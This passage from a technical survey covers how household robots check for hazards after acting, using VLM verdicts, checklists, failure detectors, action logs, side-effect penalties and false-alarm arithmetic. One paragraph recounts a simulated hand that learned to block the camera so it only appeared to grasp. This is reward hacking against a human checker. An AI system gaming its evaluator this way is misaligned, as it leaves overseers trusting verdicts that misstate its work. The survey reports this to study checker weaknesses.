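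Other systems focus on choosing the viewpoint. *GraspView* (2025) renders possible views from a 3D model of the scene, has a VLM score them, and moves the robot only to the best one. *I-Perceive* (2026) predicts the camera position that would satisfy a request in words. For a safety check, the request might be "show the front edge of the shelf". Neither system was designed for safety checks, and GraspView is specifically for grasping.

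A moving camera also involves a trade-off between coverage and detail. The robot in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) has only a wrist camera, which at first shows part of the table. It raises the camera for an overview, then hovers 30 cm above the table to measure objects again. In a post-action check, every such move takes time and brings the arm close to things that may be unstable. It also makes before-and-after images harder to compare, because everything in the image shifts when the viewpoint changes. To compare them, the robot would have to return to its earlier position, or the system would need a 3D record of the scene.

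To check only whether the gripper still holds something, the robot can bring the gripper to the camera instead, an option that *Sim2Real Transfer for Vision-Based Grasp Verification* (2025) mentions. This doesn't work for checking a shelf. Closed containers are harder still, because the robot has to open them to see inside, and opening them is another action with its own risks. If the robot is the one closing the door, it can avoid this problem by taking the image first.

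### Hazards a camera cannot show

An electric hob that is off but still hot can look exactly like a cold one. An ordinary colour camera may pick up a clue to the heat, such as the position of a knob, but it doesn't measure temperature.

| Hazard | What a colour image might show | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | A glowing ring, steam | Thermal camera or temperature probe |
| Gas | An open knob with no flame | Gas detector |
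| Electrical fault | A damaged cable, scorch marks | Leakage-current or power monitor |
| Contamination | A visible stain | A record of what touched what, or a laboratory test |
| Internal damage | A dent or crack on the surface | Force or sound recorded at impact, or X-ray inspection |

These sensors have limits too. A thermal camera can read shiny metal as much cooler than it is, and a gas detector responds only once the gas reaches it. A hard knock in the force record is a reason to inspect a battery, but it doesn't prove damage. Contamination is hard to detect even in a simulator, where SafeManip reads it from stored object properties when shape and movement are not enough. A real robot would have to keep its own record, for example that a knife has cut raw chicken.

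Published measurements for robots are easier to find for distance and touch than for heat or gas. Farooq and colleagues added data from LiDAR, which measures distance with a laser, and from the robot's own motion sensors. With 32 frames, Qwen's recall of "potentially unsafe" scenes (the share it recognised) rose from 30.9% to 50.4%. This gain is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had labelled the scenes largely by distance, so the added data came close to giving the model the answer. When they compared the recordings one by one, the model's balanced score across all three safety classes did not improve significantly.

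Depth cameras measure the distance to each point in the image, but they are not always reliable for checking a gap at a shelf edge. In *ShapeGrasp* (2026), depth data from the wrist camera was available in only 50 of 90 runs, mainly because the camera was often too close to the object. Poor light and shiny or transparent surfaces, such as a glass bottle, also make depth data less reliable.

Touch sensors can detect some things that cameras miss. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), for example, includes a task in which a robot retrieves a marker from an opaque bag. *ProbeAct* (2026) detects a dropped object without any added sensor, by using the gripper's width to check whether the fingers suddenly close completely while the arm is moving. But touch sensors in the hand can't detect what happens to an object after the robot releases it, so noticing that a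 bottle has started to slide still requires a camera or a sensor in the shelf.

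## How images become a safety verdict

To decide whether an image shows a hazard, a system must compare it with something. The six main designs differ mostly in what they compare it with.

| Design | What it uses | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The image and a general question about danger | "Safe" or "dangerous", usually with a reason |
| Checklist | The image and a list of safety rules | An answer for each rule |
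| Object relations | Images from before and after | A list of changes |
| Trained failure detector | Images and the instruction | "Success" or "failure" |
| Verifier in the control loop | Recent frames and the current subgoal | Move on, keep trying or recover |
| Memory of past steps | A log of the robot's actions | Duties the robot has not met |

### Asking the model directly

The simplest design sends the image taken after the action to a VLM with a question such as "Is anything in this scene dangerous now?" The VLM returns a verdict and a reason. This design needs no training data or list of rules, and the VLM might detect a hazard that nobody thought to list.

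The result depends heavily on the prompt. *HomeSafe-Bench* includes one that sorts risks into four levels by how badly they could injure people or damage the home. Another, meant for fast warnings, tells the VLM to watch for a robot less than 50 cm from any object, person or piece of furniture. These prompts are for video of a robot at work. The distance cue would not suit a check afterwards, because a robot that has just put down a bottle is nearly always within 50 cm of something, and almost every placement would raise an alarm.

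More elaborate prompts can make the answers worse. Pacaud and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a robot or person had completed a step in 357 real examples from the RoboVQA dataset. It was right 79% of the time with a plain prompt and 66% with one that made it question itself first. Marking up the image may help more. When Lu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of visible objects as boxes, the share of hazards it named before planning rose from 47.8% to 65.7%. Captions the models wrote themselves didn't help, probably because they left out the exact positions that matter for safety.

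Both tests used models that are now old, and neither measured safety verdicts on finished actions. A direct question also leaves "dangerous" undefined. One VLM may label every knife on a counter as dangerous while another labels a glass at the edge as safe, and in either case the developer has no rule to correct.

### A checklist of rules

A checklist defines what counts as dangerous. For IS-Bench, Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate safety principles for household scenes, then filtered them by hand to 30. GPT-4o turned the principles into conditions for each task. Each condition is written both as a question a person can read, such as "Is the stove turned off?", and as a formal expression a program can evaluate, in this case "not toggled stove".

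A camera-based check could use the two forms together:

1. The robot turns on the stove, which activates the rule.
2. When the check runs, the VLM receives the image and the question "Is the stove turned off?"
3. The VLM's answer sets the value of "toggled" for the stove.
4. A program evaluates "not toggled stove" and, if the condition is false, reports which rule the robot broke.

In IS-Bench, the simulator supplies the value of "toggled", so the benchmark doesn't test steps 2 and 3. If a VLM supplied the value and misread a knob, the program would apply the rule correctly to the wrong value.

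Some rules are also easier to write as a visual question than as a formal condition, or the other way round. Lu and colleagues left nine of their 30 principles without a formal condition, including drying a wet floor and wiping up water spilled on a wooden worktop. A camera image might well show the puddle, so the visual question is still useful. A simulator can easily check that a hot liquid has cooled before the robot puts it on a wooden surface, but a colour image may not show the temperature.

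A checklist typically fails because a rule is missing or vague. One of the 30 principles is to put fragile objects on "low surfaces", and the VLM has to decide what counts as low. No principle covers a glass that the robot's elbow has pushed to the edge, because the three rules about falling objects are each tied to a particular action. Two apply after the robot places a fragile or round object, and the third applies before it wipes a surface.

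### Comparing object relations

Comparing the scene before and after a robot acts can reveal a glass displaced by the robot's elbow, without needing a rule about elbows. *REFLECT* (2023), by Liu, Bahety and Song, was an early system of this kind. It turned camera images and other sensor data into scene graphs, which list objects, their states and their spatial relations. A language model then used a summary of how the graphs changed to explain why a robot had failed at its task.

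A safety check can use the same representation. Let G₁ be the set of relations before the action, G₂ the set afterwards, and E the changes the action should cause. The unexplained changes are:

U = (relations in G₁ or G₂ but not both) − E

Suppose the robot moves a bottle from the counter to a shelf. E contains the loss of "bottle on counter" and the gain of "bottle on shelf". If "glass near edge of counter" is in G₂ but not in G₁, that relation remains in U.

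The check then has to decide whether each unexplained change is dangerous. A glass near an edge probably is, but a spoon that has moved from one side of a plate to the other probably isn't. The other weakness is in building the graphs. If the robot's arm hides the glass in the second image, the glass seems to have vanished. If the system only records "on", "in" and "beside", a bottle in the middle of the shelf and one hanging over the edge are both recorded as "on" the shelf.

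### Models trained on robot failures

Instead of building graphs, a developer can train a VLM on examples of robots succeeding and failing. Examples of failure are hard to collect because most robot datasets contain mainly successful demonstrations, so researchers usually create failures artificially.

*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) altered successful runs in a simulator so that the robot failed in one of seven ways. Six were control errors, such as an incomplete grasp or a missing rotation, and the seventh was choosing the wrong object. The paper then trained a model to recognise the failures and explain them in words.

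Guardian, the detector by Pacaud and colleagues, receives before-and-after images, the overall task and a description of the step. It returns a written analysis followed by a verdict of success or failure. A separate mode judges a plan before the robot starts. The dataset has more than 36,000 examples and includes both simulated and real data. To create failures in the simulator, the researchers changed the robot's actions, for example so that the gripper never closed. For real recordings, they usually changed the text instead, pairing a recording of one action with an instruction for another. They also created some failures by replacing the final image with the first one, as if nothing had happened.

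Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) created all the failure examples for *I-FailSense* by mismatching instructions. They took successful runs of 34 simulated tasks and paired half of their examples with a wrong instruction of the same type, such as "lift the red block" for a robot lifting the blue one. The model places several frames of a run side by side in a single image. The VLM and three small classifiers attached to its inner layers then vote on the verdict, with two votes for the VLM and one for each classifier.

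Pacaud and colleagues compared the detectors on three sets of real examples that were not in Guardian's training data. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on whether a step had succeeded.

| Model | RoboFail (153 examples) | UR5-Fail (140) | RoboVQA (357) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no robot training | 80% | 77% | 79% |
| AHA (figure from its own paper) | 64% | – | – |
| I-FailSense, as released | 43% | 47% | 53% |
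| I-FailSense, retrained on Guardian's data | 76% | 55% | 58% |
| Guardian | 86% | 77% | 85% |

Guardian did best overall, though on UR5-Fail it only matched GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. I-FailSense did much worse here than in the tests by Grislain and colleagues, where it reached 91% on its own simulated tasks and detected 89% of failures in a test modelled on AHA's data. The 89% is hard to interpret because that test contained only failures, so a detector that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

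Their results on real recordings are closer to those of Pacaud and colleagues. On 276 recordings, half with a wrong instruction, I-FailSense reached 74% after they retrained its classifiers on real data. Qwen2.5-VL, a general model with no such training, reached 75%. The paper's precision and recall imply that the retrained I-FailSense caught about 79% of the mismatches and wrongly rejected about 30% of the successes. Training on simulated failures doesn't transfer reliably to real cameras.

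### A verifier inside the control loop

Guardian and I-FailSense give a verdict on an attempt. A verifier inside the control loop also uses that verdict to decide what the robot does next.

*Agentic Robot* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses three models. GPT-4o splits the task into subgoals, the VLA policy OpenVLA carries them out, and a small VLM checks progress every 20 frames, or about every two seconds. The VLM works from a buffer of recent images, which typically shows two moments half a second apart, each from a fixed camera and a wrist camera.

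At each check, the VLM first judges whether the robot has completed the subgoal. If so, the robot moves on to the next one. If not, the VLM judges whether the robot is stuck or still trying. Signs of being stuck include an arm that has stopped moving, a failed grasp and a repeated back-and-forth motion. A robot that is still trying continues, while one that is stuck makes a recovery movement, such as lifting the gripper, and tries again.

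On ten long simulated tasks, the full system succeeded 61.8% of the time, compared with 53.7% for OpenVLA given the whole instruction without subgoals. When Yang and colleagues replaced the verifier, a VLM fine-tuned on about 500 labelled examples, with the same kind of VLM without that fine-tuning, success fell to 35.3%. The untrained verifier often failed to detect that a subgoal was complete, so the robot kept repeating it. Another passage in the paper puts the gain from fine-tuning at only 7.8 points, which would mean that the untrained verifier was about as good as having none.

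Pacaud and colleagues saw a similar effect with a real robot arm. They ran 60 trials under normal conditions and 60 in which a person moved or swapped objects.

| Verifier | Successes, normal | Successes, with interference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| General VLM | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The general VLM helped when failures were common but made results somewhat worse when they were rare. A safety check could have the same problem, because if the robot usually leaves the kitchen safe, the check has few real hazards to find and many chances to interrupt unnecessarily.

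The verifier by Yang and colleagues also has a weakness that extra training on subgoals wouldn't fix. In one task, the robot has to put two moka pots on a stove. It often puts the first in the centre, leaving no room for the second. The verifier passes this placement because the first subgoal is complete. A bottle placed at the edge of a shelf would pass for the same reason.

A safety version could keep the two-question structure, asking whether the scene is safe and, if not, whether anything is still moving. But it would need a longer buffer. The bottle in the earlier example slides at 2 mm per second, so it moves only 1 mm, less than a pixel, between two frames half a second apart. The verifier also moves on as soon as it judges a subgoal complete, which is roughly when a safety check should start its settling window.

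### Memory of past steps

The IS-Bench results suggested that a stove left on can be easier to detect from a log of the robot's actions than from an image.

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail that uses such a log in what the paper calls backward reflective reasoning. Before the task starts, a VLM reads the instruction and writes rules about the order and timing of actions. Each rule has a trigger action, a response action and a maximum number of steps between them. There are three types:

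- A prerequisite requires one action to come before another. The robot must take the fork out of the microwave before turning the microwave on.
- An obligation requires a later action within a set number of steps. After turning on the stove, the robot must turn it off again.
- An adjacency rule requires the response to follow immediately.

Before each new action, a program compares the active rules with the log:

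L = ψ₁ or ψ₂ or … or ψₙ

Each ψ is 1 if the robot has violated the corresponding rule and 0 otherwise, so a single violation makes L equal 1. The guardrail then adds the missing action to the plan, and the robot resumes the original task. In the paper's simulated tests, this raised the average share of safe plans on long tasks from 10% to about 37%.

The backward check in *RoboSafe* uses the log and the proposed action, while a separate part uses the current image to judge whether the next action is safe. The backward check can therefore detect that the robot never tried to turn off a stove. But if the robot tried and its fingers slipped on the knob, the log still contains "turn off stove", so the check misses the failure. It also can't detect that a person has turned the stove back on.

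Counting in steps causes two further problems. A single step, such as "Wait for the noodles to cook", may last ten minutes. And because the check runs before the next action, nothing triggers it after the last one. One solution is to treat "done" as an action, so that the robot can't finish until it has met its obligations.

### From task failure to harm

Trained detectors and subgoal verifiers judge the scene against the instruction, so they mostly detect task failure. Guardian and I-FailSense, for example, are trained with mismatched examples, in which the same recording counts as a success with one instruction and a failure with another. The models therefore have to learn whether the text and the images agree. But a glass at the edge of a counter is equally likely to fall whatever the instruction was, and these examples don't train the models to detect that risk.

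A detector can catch unsafe successes, such as the falling bottle in Luo and colleagues' coffee-can task, only if it checks more than the object named in the instruction. It also needs a definition of harm, either written rules or a comparison with an earlier state.

If the detector learns from examples, they need to include unsafe successes. A useful pair would have the same instruction and a successful placement in both images, with the bottle in the middle of the shelf in one and at the edge in the other. Choi and colleagues trained EMBGuard on similar pairs for proposed actions, and the approach should also work for results. These pairs may still be difficult to classify, since Guardian performs worst at detecting when the right object has ended up in the wrong place.

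A partial shortcut is to replace a failure detector's subgoal with a safety condition, such as "every glass is at least 10 cm from an edge". The detector would then check the condition as if it were a task. Its accuracy on ordinary subgoals would be weak evidence of how well this works, because its training contains few conditions about objects the robot was never supposed to touch.

### Measuring side effects

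Research on side effects offers a more general way to look for harm that the goal does not mention. A side effect is a change that the task did not require, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. The aim is to discourage such changes without listing every object the robot should leave alone.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, proposed to measure how many future possibilities an action removes. Let R(x; y) describe how easily an agent can get from state x to state y. In a simple world without chance, it equals γⁿ, where n is the smallest number of steps needed and γ is a number just below 1. If the agent can never reach y, R is 0. The penalty for being in state s instead of a baseline state b is:

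d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum runs over all states y, and |S| is the number of states. The "max" penalizes the agent for losing options but does not reward it for gaining new ones.

Take a world with only three states, in which a glass is in the middle of a counter, at the edge or broken. Let γ be 0.9. The robot can move the glass between the first two states in one step and can break it from either in one step, but can't repair it. If the baseline is the glass in the middle, the penalty for breaking it is (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3, or about 0.63. The penalty for leaving it at the edge is (0.1 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.03, because the robot can move it back in one step.

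This ranking is a problem for a post-action check. The broken glass is the worse outcome, but the robot can still save the glass at the edge. Similarly, a stove left on gets a low penalty because one turn of the knob would undo it. The measure also penalizes intended changes. Cooking noodles gets a penalty even when someone asked for them, because they can't be uncooked.

The choice of baseline matters as well, and each obvious option causes trouble:

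- With the starting state as the baseline, the robot is responsible for everything that has changed since the task began. If a person eats a sandwich in the meantime, the robot has an incentive to stop them.
- With inaction as the baseline, the comparison is with what would have happened if the robot had never acted. This removes the sandwich problem but can reward undoing a good result. A robot that earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt could then put it back on the belt, so that the vase breaks as it would have done anyway.
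- With stepwise inaction, the comparison is with doing nothing for only the latest step. Once the vase is safe, the baseline also contains a safe vase, so putting it back no longer lowers the penalty. But this comparison can miss delayed effects unless it also considers how both situations would develop.

Krakovna and colleagues favour the stepwise baseline and handle delayed effects by projecting both situations forward with the agent doing nothing. A similar projection would help with the glass and the stove. The stove may look harmless now, but leaving it on for an hour beside a towel is much worse.

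The method was meant for training agents, and its exact form needs a list of possible states, which no camera can supply for a kitchen. A practical check can borrow the idea by comparing images from just before and just after each action. For every unexplained change, the check can then assess whether the robot could undo it and what would happen if nobody did. The earlier image is an imperfect baseline, because a person or a pet may have moved something between the two images.

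### A worked example: cooking noodles

Suppose a robot has to cook noodles. It fills a pot, turns on the stove, cooks the noodles and moves the pot to the counter. An ordinary goal checker would record a success.

*SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark and safety system for embodied agents, divides safety rules into three types that suit this task. But its tests use an LLM to judge the robot's planned actions against the rules, without carrying out the actions.

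| Type | Formal condition | Noodle rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | φ(sₜ) = 1 at every step t | Nothing flammable is beside the burner | Image |
| Causal | index(p) < index(q) | The robot fills the pot before turning on the stove | Log |
| Temporal | t₁ ≤ tₐ ≤ t₂ | The robot turns off the stove before the task ends | Log and image |

In the first condition, φ is a test of the scene and sₜ is the scene's state at step t. In the second, p must come before q in the list of actions. In the third, tₐ is the step at which the robot performs action a. The causal rule is most useful before the robot turns on the stove, so the final check below leaves it out and adds a comparison of objects outside the task.

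The check uses three images. The robot takes `before` just before it lifts the pot, `after` when the gripper releases it, and `later` at the end of a five-second settling window.

```
check(log, before, after, later):
    alarms = []
    unclear = []

    # Is the stove off?
    logged = "turn off stove" follows the last "turn on stove" in log
    seen = ask(later, "Is the stove turned off?")  # yes, no, can't tell
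    if seen is "no" or (seen is "can't tell" and not logged):
        add "stove may still be on" to alarms
    else if seen is "can't tell" or not logged:
        add "stove state uncertain" to unclear

    # Is anything likely to catch fire?
    if ask(later, "Is anything flammable beside the burner?") is "yes":
        add "flammable object beside burner" to alarms

    # Has the robot disturbed anything else?
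    for each object outside the task:
        if it moved between after and later:
            add "object still moving" to alarms
        else if it moved between before and later and is near an edge:
            add "object moved near edge" to alarms

    if alarms: return "dangerous", alarms
    if unclear: return "unclear", unclear
    return "safe"
```

In this run, the log contains "turn on stove" but not "turn off stove", and the last image shows the knob in the "on" position. A glass that stood in the middle of the counter before the robot moved the pot is now 2 cm from the edge. The result could read:

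> The scene is **dangerous**. The stove is still on. Its knob points to "on", and the log contains no action that turned it off. A glass has moved to within 2 cm of the counter's edge since the robot lifted the pot.

The log and the image can each catch problems that the other misses. If the robot had tried to turn off the stove but its fingers had slipped, the log would still list the action, but the image would show the stove on. If the pot had hidden the knob, the missing action in the log would still indicate a problem. When the log contains no "turn off stove" but the VLM classifies the stove as off, the result is "unclear", since either a person turned it off or the VLM is wrong.

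The explanation should name the evidence so that a person can check it. In a sample of 300 cases, Pacaud and colleagues found that Guardian's verdict always matched its written analysis. The analysis is therefore useful for tracing a mistake, but it can still describe the images incorrectly. For example, a model that misreads a stove's knob can wrongly conclude that the stove is off and give a consistent explanation for that verdict.

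Adding rules lets the check find more kinds of hazard, but each rule can also raise false alarms. If each of the three parts raised a false alarm in 5% of safe scenes, and their errors were independent, about 14% of safe scenes would trigger an alarm.

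## How often the verdict is wrong

A check's recall is the share of real hazards it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe scenes it flags. The 5% false-alarm rate in the last example was an assumption. Most measured rates come from related tasks: monitoring robots as they drive, recognising contact with a forbidden object, and detecting failed tasks.

### Robots that are already too close

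In the mobile-robot tests by Farooq and colleagues, the three small VLMs (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision) had to classify 34,912 camera frames from 25 recordings as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The correct label depended mostly on distance. In one of the three datasets, for example, a frame was unsafe if the robot touched something or came within 0.6 metres of a pedestrian. About 4% of the frames (1,419) were unsafe.

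Recall of the unsafe frames was at most 1.06% across the 96 combinations of model, input and number of frames, which means that no model recognised more than about 15 of the 1,419 unsafe frames. Overall accuracy barely reflects this failure. Qwen scored highest, at 73.4%, but answering "safe" every time would have scored 71.6%.

No configuration gave a well-timed warning for more than 19 of the 86 unsafe events, although the models seemed much better at warning in advance when timing was ignored. Farooq and colleagues counted "potentially unsafe" as a warning, and two InternVL configurations gave one before 84 of the events, but most of InternVL's warnings came too early to be useful. A model that always answered "potentially unsafe" would have warned before all 86.

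The paper suggests that images from the moment of a collision may be harder to read because the camera moves quickly, the picture blurs or something blocks the view. If blur and camera movement are the main causes, a later check should be more accurate because it can wait until the camera is still, though waiting doesn't help if the robot's arm is in the way.

The labels are another possible explanation. The prompt described an unsafe state as contact, collision, extreme proximity or an unavoidable collision, but gave no distances. A model could reasonably call a person 55 cm away "potentially unsafe" and be marked wrong. If this happened often, a system that raised an alarm for either label would have caught many of the frames, but the recall figure doesn't show how often it did.

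These small models had no training for the task, so the 1% figure is a poor guide to what the best current models can do. It does suggest asking a post-action check about harm that could happen as well as harm already under way, for example "Could anything here fall?" instead of only "Is anything falling?"

### Contact on a tabletop

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tested larger and newer models on something closer to a post-action check. They gave eleven VLMs images of a simulated robot arm and a constraint such as "avoid the wine bottle". Each image combined a view of the scene with a view from the robot's wrist. The robot violated the constraint if it touched the bottle, pushed something else into it or knocked it over. A bottle lying on its side still counted as a violation after the robot had moved away.

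The main test used 250 frames with a violation and 250 without. The table shows six of the eleven models.

| Model | Violations recognised | Safe frames wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 5.2% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 64.4% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 0% | 0% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for robotics, had the best overall accuracy but missed 44% of the violations, even though the prompt named the object to watch and listed what counted as a violation. A general question about danger would provide less guidance. RoboBrain2.0 caught more violations, but only by flagging nearly two thirds of the safe frames, and Cosmos v3 Super reported no violation in any image. Ten of the eleven models were more accurate on safe frames than on violations, which is the wrong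 bias for a safety check.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 still missed most violations when it was given several frames instead of one. In a test with 276 ten-frame sequences, each about a second long, it recognised 37.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 8% of the safe sequences. The sequences and single frames were different samples, so this doesn't prove that video makes the model worse. A sequence also counted as a violation if the contact appeared in only one of its ten frames.

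Tabbara and colleagues also showed the models 500 pairs of images and asked which was safer. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 chose correctly 57.8% of the time and GPT-5.5 65.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Half of the pairs showed two safe states or two violations, so the model had to rank them by distance or severity. Comparing images from before and after an action would often be easier, but these scores are too low to assume that models would do it accurately.

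Some of the errors probably come from mistakes in basic perception. When asked which object the gripper was holding, if any, GPT-5.5 was right 46% of the time and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 74.2%. A model that confuses the held object with the one behind it will struggle to tell whether the robot has broken a rule. The dataset's videos are only 256 by 256 pixels, so a sharper camera might help.

Some cases remain ambiguous even at higher resolution. When Tabbara and colleagues tested their learned safety filter, the arm and an obstacle sometimes overlapped in the main camera's view. Without depth information, the image could not show whether they were touching or one was behind the other.

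A well-known early example of the same ambiguity comes from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots using people's preferences between short video clips. One simulated hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The people judging the clips had no second viewpoint to reveal the gap. The example also shows that training a robot to earn good verdicts from a checker can favour whatever behaviour the checker misjudges. People can also make images misleading on purpose.

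### Collisions that models explain away

A model can describe a scene accurately and still reach the wrong verdict. Wang, Xu and Huang studied this in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) using TouchSafeBench, a benchmark in which a mobile robot shares a simulated home with a person. They tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on 450 three-frame clips. A third showed safe operation, a third showed a collision with the person, and a third showed a collision with the surroundings, such as a wall or furniture.

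Averaged over the models and inputs, the models recognised 39% of collisions with the person and 21.5% of collisions with the surroundings. They correctly passed 76% to 79% of the safe clips. The 21.5% figure is slightly too low, because 22 of the 150 clips of collisions with the surroundings also showed contact with the person, and the benchmark accepted only one answer per clip.

The false negatives often came from bad reasoning about the robot's body. In one example, a wall filled the view of the camera on the robot's gripper. The model detected the wall but discounted it because the robot's body was behind the camera. In other cases, a model recognized that the robot was right up against a doorway but didn't classify this as a collision without visible overlap or deformation. A post-action check that required similar evidence would pass a bottle at the edge of a shelf until it visibly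 started to fall.

In a typical false alarm, the model reported a collision because a person was close to the camera, although the person was standing still or was outside the robot's path. In a post-action check, a knife beside a chopping board could similarly cause a false alarm.

False alarms were more common when the models had to predict a collision. They correctly passed only 44% of near misses in that test, compared with 79% when they judged the current state. A post-action check involves both tasks, because it has to judge whether a glass is broken and predict whether a glass near the edge will fall.

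In the current-state test, an expert who labelled the same clips was right on 75.3% of them with all four camera views, compared with 58.2% for GPT-5.5, the best model. With only the robot's arm camera and a camera on the person's head, the expert's accuracy fell to 61%, and the expert was particularly weak on collisions with the surroundings. A better model therefore couldn't eliminate all the errors, because some of the images don't contain the necessary evidence.

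Wang and colleagues also ran a small test on real recordings of a robot moving among people. GPT-5.5 had to decide whether the robot was within one metre of the person wearing the camera. It was right on 52% of 50 clips, about the same as guessing. It applied the one-metre rule correctly to its own distance estimates in 49 clips, but those estimates correlated only weakly (0.24) with the measured distances.

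A checklist rule such as "every glass must be at least 10 cm from an edge" could have the same problem. Distances on a shelf may be easier to judge than distances across a room, because the glass and the edge appear close together in the image. A depth measurement or a calibrated camera would still be a better basis for the rule than the model's estimate.

### Errors in placement

Guardian, the failure detector by Pacaud and colleagues, misjudged whether the robot had completed its step in 14% of the RoboFail examples and 23% of those in UR5-Fail. The higher figure may be more realistic, because the failures in UR5-Fail happened while a policy was running the robot, whereas people created those in RoboFail by controlling the robot remotely. But UR5-Fail has only 140 examples, so its error rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

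Guardian is weak at recognising when the right object is in the wrong place. This matters more for safety than its average score because many final-state hazards are of this type. Often only the object's height or orientation shows the problem. For example, a bottle may be leaning slightly or have one side of its base resting on a spoon.

Guardian's training data may contribute to this weakness, since many of its real-robot failures differ from successes only in the instruction. Changing a preposition can teach a model to distinguish "in the drawer" from "on the drawer", but it doesn't add images of a bottle left leaning when it should be upright. The training data does include some examples of objects left in the wrong position or state, but only in simulation.

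More training on data like Guardian's seems to bring limited gains. Training another model, Cosmos-Reason2, on Guardian's data raised its accuracy by 4 points on RoboFail, 6 on UR5-Fail and 1 on RoboVQA.

### When real hazards are rare

Even a check with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms if hazards are rare. Suppose a robot carries out 1,000 actions and 5 of them leave a hazard. A check with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag, on average, 4.5 of the 5 hazards and about 50 of the 995 safe scenes. Only about 8% of those roughly 54 alarms would be real.

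That percentage is the check's precision, the share of alarms that are real hazards. If p is the share of actions that leave a hazard, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The table shows the same calculation for three models from the single-image test by Tabbara and colleagues. For illustration, the calculation assumes that the models' error rates would be the same for a robot that leaves 5 hazards per 1,000 actions.

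| Check | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 4.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 48 | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 88 | 3% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 4.3 | 0.7 | 641 | 0.7% |

In the original test, 92% of the alarms from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 were real, because half of the frames contained a violation. The model would make the same kinds of error in a home, but there would be far more safe scenes for every unsafe one. Its false-alarm rate might also be lower there, since the safe frames in the test came from scenes the researchers had designed to be prone to collisions.

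Precision depends strongly on how often the robot leaves a hazard, which nobody has measured well for ordinary housework. With 50 hazards in 1,000 actions instead of 5, the check in the example would catch 45 and raise about 48 false alarms, so nearly half of its alarms would be real. As the robot improves and leaves fewer hazards, a larger share of the same check's alarms will be false.

With 5 hazards in 1,000 actions and 90% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45% for half of the alarms to be real. Showing that a check is this good requires a large test. Tabbara and colleagues used 250 safe scenes in their test. Even if a check raised no false alarms in that many scenes, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (at the 95% confidence level).

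A check with low precision can still be useful. If the robot responds to an alarm only by taking another picture, 50 false alarms in 1,000 actions may be acceptable, but they would be much more disruptive if it stopped work or moved things each time.

### What a second check adds

Suppose a second check examines only the scenes the first one flagged. If it also has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first check's, it confirms 4.05 of the 4.5 real alarms and about 2.5 of the 50 false ones. Precision rises from 8% to 62%, but the share of hazards missed also rises, from one in ten to nearly one in five.

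The improvement is much smaller if both checks make the same mistakes, such as classifying a reflection on the worktop as a puddle. In the next table, the share of real alarms that the second check confirms stays at 90%, and only how often it repeats a false alarm changes.

| False alarms the second check repeats | Real alarms left | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 4.05 | 2.5 | 62% |
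| 50% | 4.05 | 25 | 14% |
| 90% | 4.05 | 45 | 8% |

In the last row, the second check confirms real and false alarms at the same rate, so precision is no better than with one check. The second check also dismisses some real hazards that the first one flagged.

A designer who cares more about missed hazards can have the system raise an alarm if *either* check finds a problem. If the two checks' errors were independent, recall would rise to 99%, but false alarms would nearly double to 97. Shared errors reduce the benefit here too, because the second check misses the same hazards as the first.

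Asking the same model again does little to catch its mistakes. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the same 120 clips three times. Its accuracy at recognising the current state averaged 45.3% across the runs, and was 44.2% when they took the majority answer. For imminent collisions, the figures were 49.7% and 50%. Any two runs gave the same answer on about nine clips in ten, so most of the mistakes were the same each time. Rewording the prompt didn't help much either. The best of three alternatives improved accuracy by 3.3 points, which could easily be chance.

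Changing the evidence had a larger effect. In the imminent-collision test, GPT-5.5 raised false alarms on 77.3% of near misses with the two body-worn cameras and on 34% with a map of the room showing how the robot and person had moved. The map alone was a poor way to recognise a collision already happening, so it would work better alongside the cameras than in place of them. Extra cameras helped GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognise current collisions, though Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 did slightly worse with them.

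For a bottle on a shelf, the second check could use a camera at a different angle, a depth measurement or a weight sensor in the shelf. For a stove, it could use the robot's action log or a power meter. These sources are sometimes wrong too, but a reflection that causes a camera error won't affect a power meter. Some of these sources can also detect hazards that no camera can show.

### One model as planner and checker

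Some robots could use the same VLM to plan a task and to check the result. This saves memory and gives the checker information about what the robot was trying to do. But if the model misreads a stove's knob as "off", it may leave "turn off the stove" out of the plan and then pass the scene for the same reason. Gaps in knowledge have a similar effect. A model that hasn't learned that a wrapper is flammable will probably not flag one next to a burner.

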